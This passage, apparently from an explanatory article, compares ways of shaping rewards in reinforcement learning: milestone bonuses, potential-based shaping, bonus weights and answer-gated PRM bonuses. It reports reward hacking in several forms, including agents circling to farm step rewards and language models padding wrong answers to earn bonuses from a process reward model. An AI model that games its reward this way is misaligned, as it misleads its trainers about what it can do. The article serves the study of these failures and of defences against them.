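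If every successful attempt must pass all the milestones, success earns 1 + M and failure earns at most M, so an agent that can reliably succeed should still do so. But the bonuses can make an agent too cautious when success is uncertain. Suppose M = 0.5, and the agent can either collect all the milestones and stop without succeeding, or take a risky route that reaches them only if it succeeds. The risky route is worth taking at any nonzero chance of success under outcome rewards alone, but only at a chance above one in three once the bonuses are added.

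Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied rewards that a language model writes as code. Their main tests used grid worlds such as DoorKey, where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect this reward, and it reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. With their discount factor of 0.99, the rewards from an endless series of such steps add up to 2, which can outweigh a goal reward of 1.

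Wang and colleagues argue that repeated bonuses are riskier than one-time bonuses in tasks that end, because they reward the agent for delaying the end. They add that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Their argument is theoretical, since they did not train agents with the same bonus in both forms.

In their results, success depended heavily on the particular reward. On the larger DoorKey grid, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 100% with bonuses that people designed and tuned. With rewards that the language model wrote in one attempt, it averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across runs. In a separate test with five generated rewards and five training seeds, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation. On a task where the agent must avoid lava, one-attempt rewards reduced the success rate from 64.4%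 to 38.2%.

Letting the model revise its reward after short test runs raised success on the larger DoorKey grid to 97.6%. But much of this gain seems to come from the prompt's list of common mistakes. When the model also had this list for its first attempt, none of six comparisons showed a statistically clear benefit from revision.

The study also tested a simple alarm for reward hacking, which went off when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. On one task, removing the alarm raised success from 71% to 100%, although each figure came from only three runs. The study gives as a possible explanation that false alarms led the language model to weaken useful rewards. An agent that has learned to collect milestones but not yet to finish the task would also trigger this alarm.

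Lidayan and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole training history. One such potential is the number of different states the agent has visited since training began. Without discounting, the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it visits a state and nothing for returning to it in a later episode. The potential can only rise and has an upper limit, so the extra reward eventually runs out.

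Lidayan and colleagues prove that potentials that are bounded and never decrease prevent reward hacking once learning has converged. According to Bahrpeyma's summary, the best policy for the shaped reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best true return. They also tested such potentials on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must build up speed to leave a valley, and reported better exploration without reward hacking.

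A learned score could be used in the same way. The potential for each problem would be the highest PRM score the model had received on it. An exploit would then raise the reward only once, rather than in every later solution. But once the model had set a high score, it would also stop earning extra reward for good reasoning.

### Small weights, fading weights and checked answers

There are simpler ways to limit a bonus. The table applies three of them to the solutions from the first example.

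| Reward | Right, 4 steps | Right, 20 steps | Wrong, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus with a weight of 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| Bonus with a weight of 0.1, only if the answer is right | 1.32 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Average score with a weight of 0.1, only if the answer is right | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |

If the weight w is below 1/L, where L is the maximum number of steps, no wrong answer can earn more than a right one. The weight must therefore be below 0.05 for solutions of up to 20 steps and below 0.001 for solutions of up to 1,000. This guarantee covers only comparisons between right and wrong answers, so a padded right answer still earns more than a short one.

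Training can be very sensitive to the weight of a learned bonus. Wang and colleagues gave agents a bonus from random network distillation, which trains a network to predict the output of a fixed random network and uses its error as a sign that a state is new. On the small DoorKey grid, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without a bonus, 100% with a bonus weight of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. Agents did not solve the larger grid at any of these weights.

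Lidayan and colleagues describe a similar problem with bonuses for varied actions. If the bonus is too large, the agent behaves so randomly that it rarely reaches anywhere new. Designers therefore have to balance the bonus against the size and frequency of the task rewards.

Another option is to reduce the bonus's weight to zero during training. The final objective is the outcome reward alone, but the policy may still show the effects of the earlier bonus. If a model has learned to write only padded wrong answers, every sample now earns zero, so the reward provides no signal for changing the policy. Bahrpeyma also warns that a schedule adds settings to tune and can give the bonus too much influence early on. He describes a method called PIES that applies outside advice to the agent's choice of actions, leaves the reward unchanged, and gradually reduces the advice's influence.

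Giving the bonus only when the answer is right, as *H²R* does, offers more direct protection. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its reasoning looks. Both versions of *H²R* without this rule did worse in a search over training settings. The rule addresses a concern in *VeriGate*, which aims to use step scores while keeping the answer checker's reliability.

As with the Thinking Reward Model, the rule can still reduce accuracy somewhat when a model cannot solve every problem. If the bonus for a right answer is at most b, a policy that maximises the total reward has at least 1/(1 + b) of the highest accuracy the model could reach. With a weight of 0.1, this minimum is 91% for the average score and 33% for the summed score over up to 20 steps, where b can be as high as 2.

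This protection depends on the answer checker. A lucky guess still earns the outcome reward, and it also earns the bonus if the PRM gives a high score to the explanation written to support it. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no reward for partial progress, so the rule loses the faster exploration that makes process advantages attractive.

### Direct comparisons are rare

Few experiments seem to have used the same learned score both as a bonus and as a potential with everything else fixed. The closest example for robots is Müller and Kudenko's adaptation of RL-VLM-F, but it compares two complete systems, so the difference in results may not come only from the form of the reward.

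*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) uses a cleaner design. It trains a simulated humanoid robot to run and uses each shaping term R(s) either directly as a reward or as the potential, with Φ(s) = R(s). The terms are handwritten, so the comparison does not test how each form handles the errors of a trained network. For language models, the worked example predicts a large difference between the two forms when solutions are long and the PRM overrates padding, but the size of this difference has not been measured in real training.
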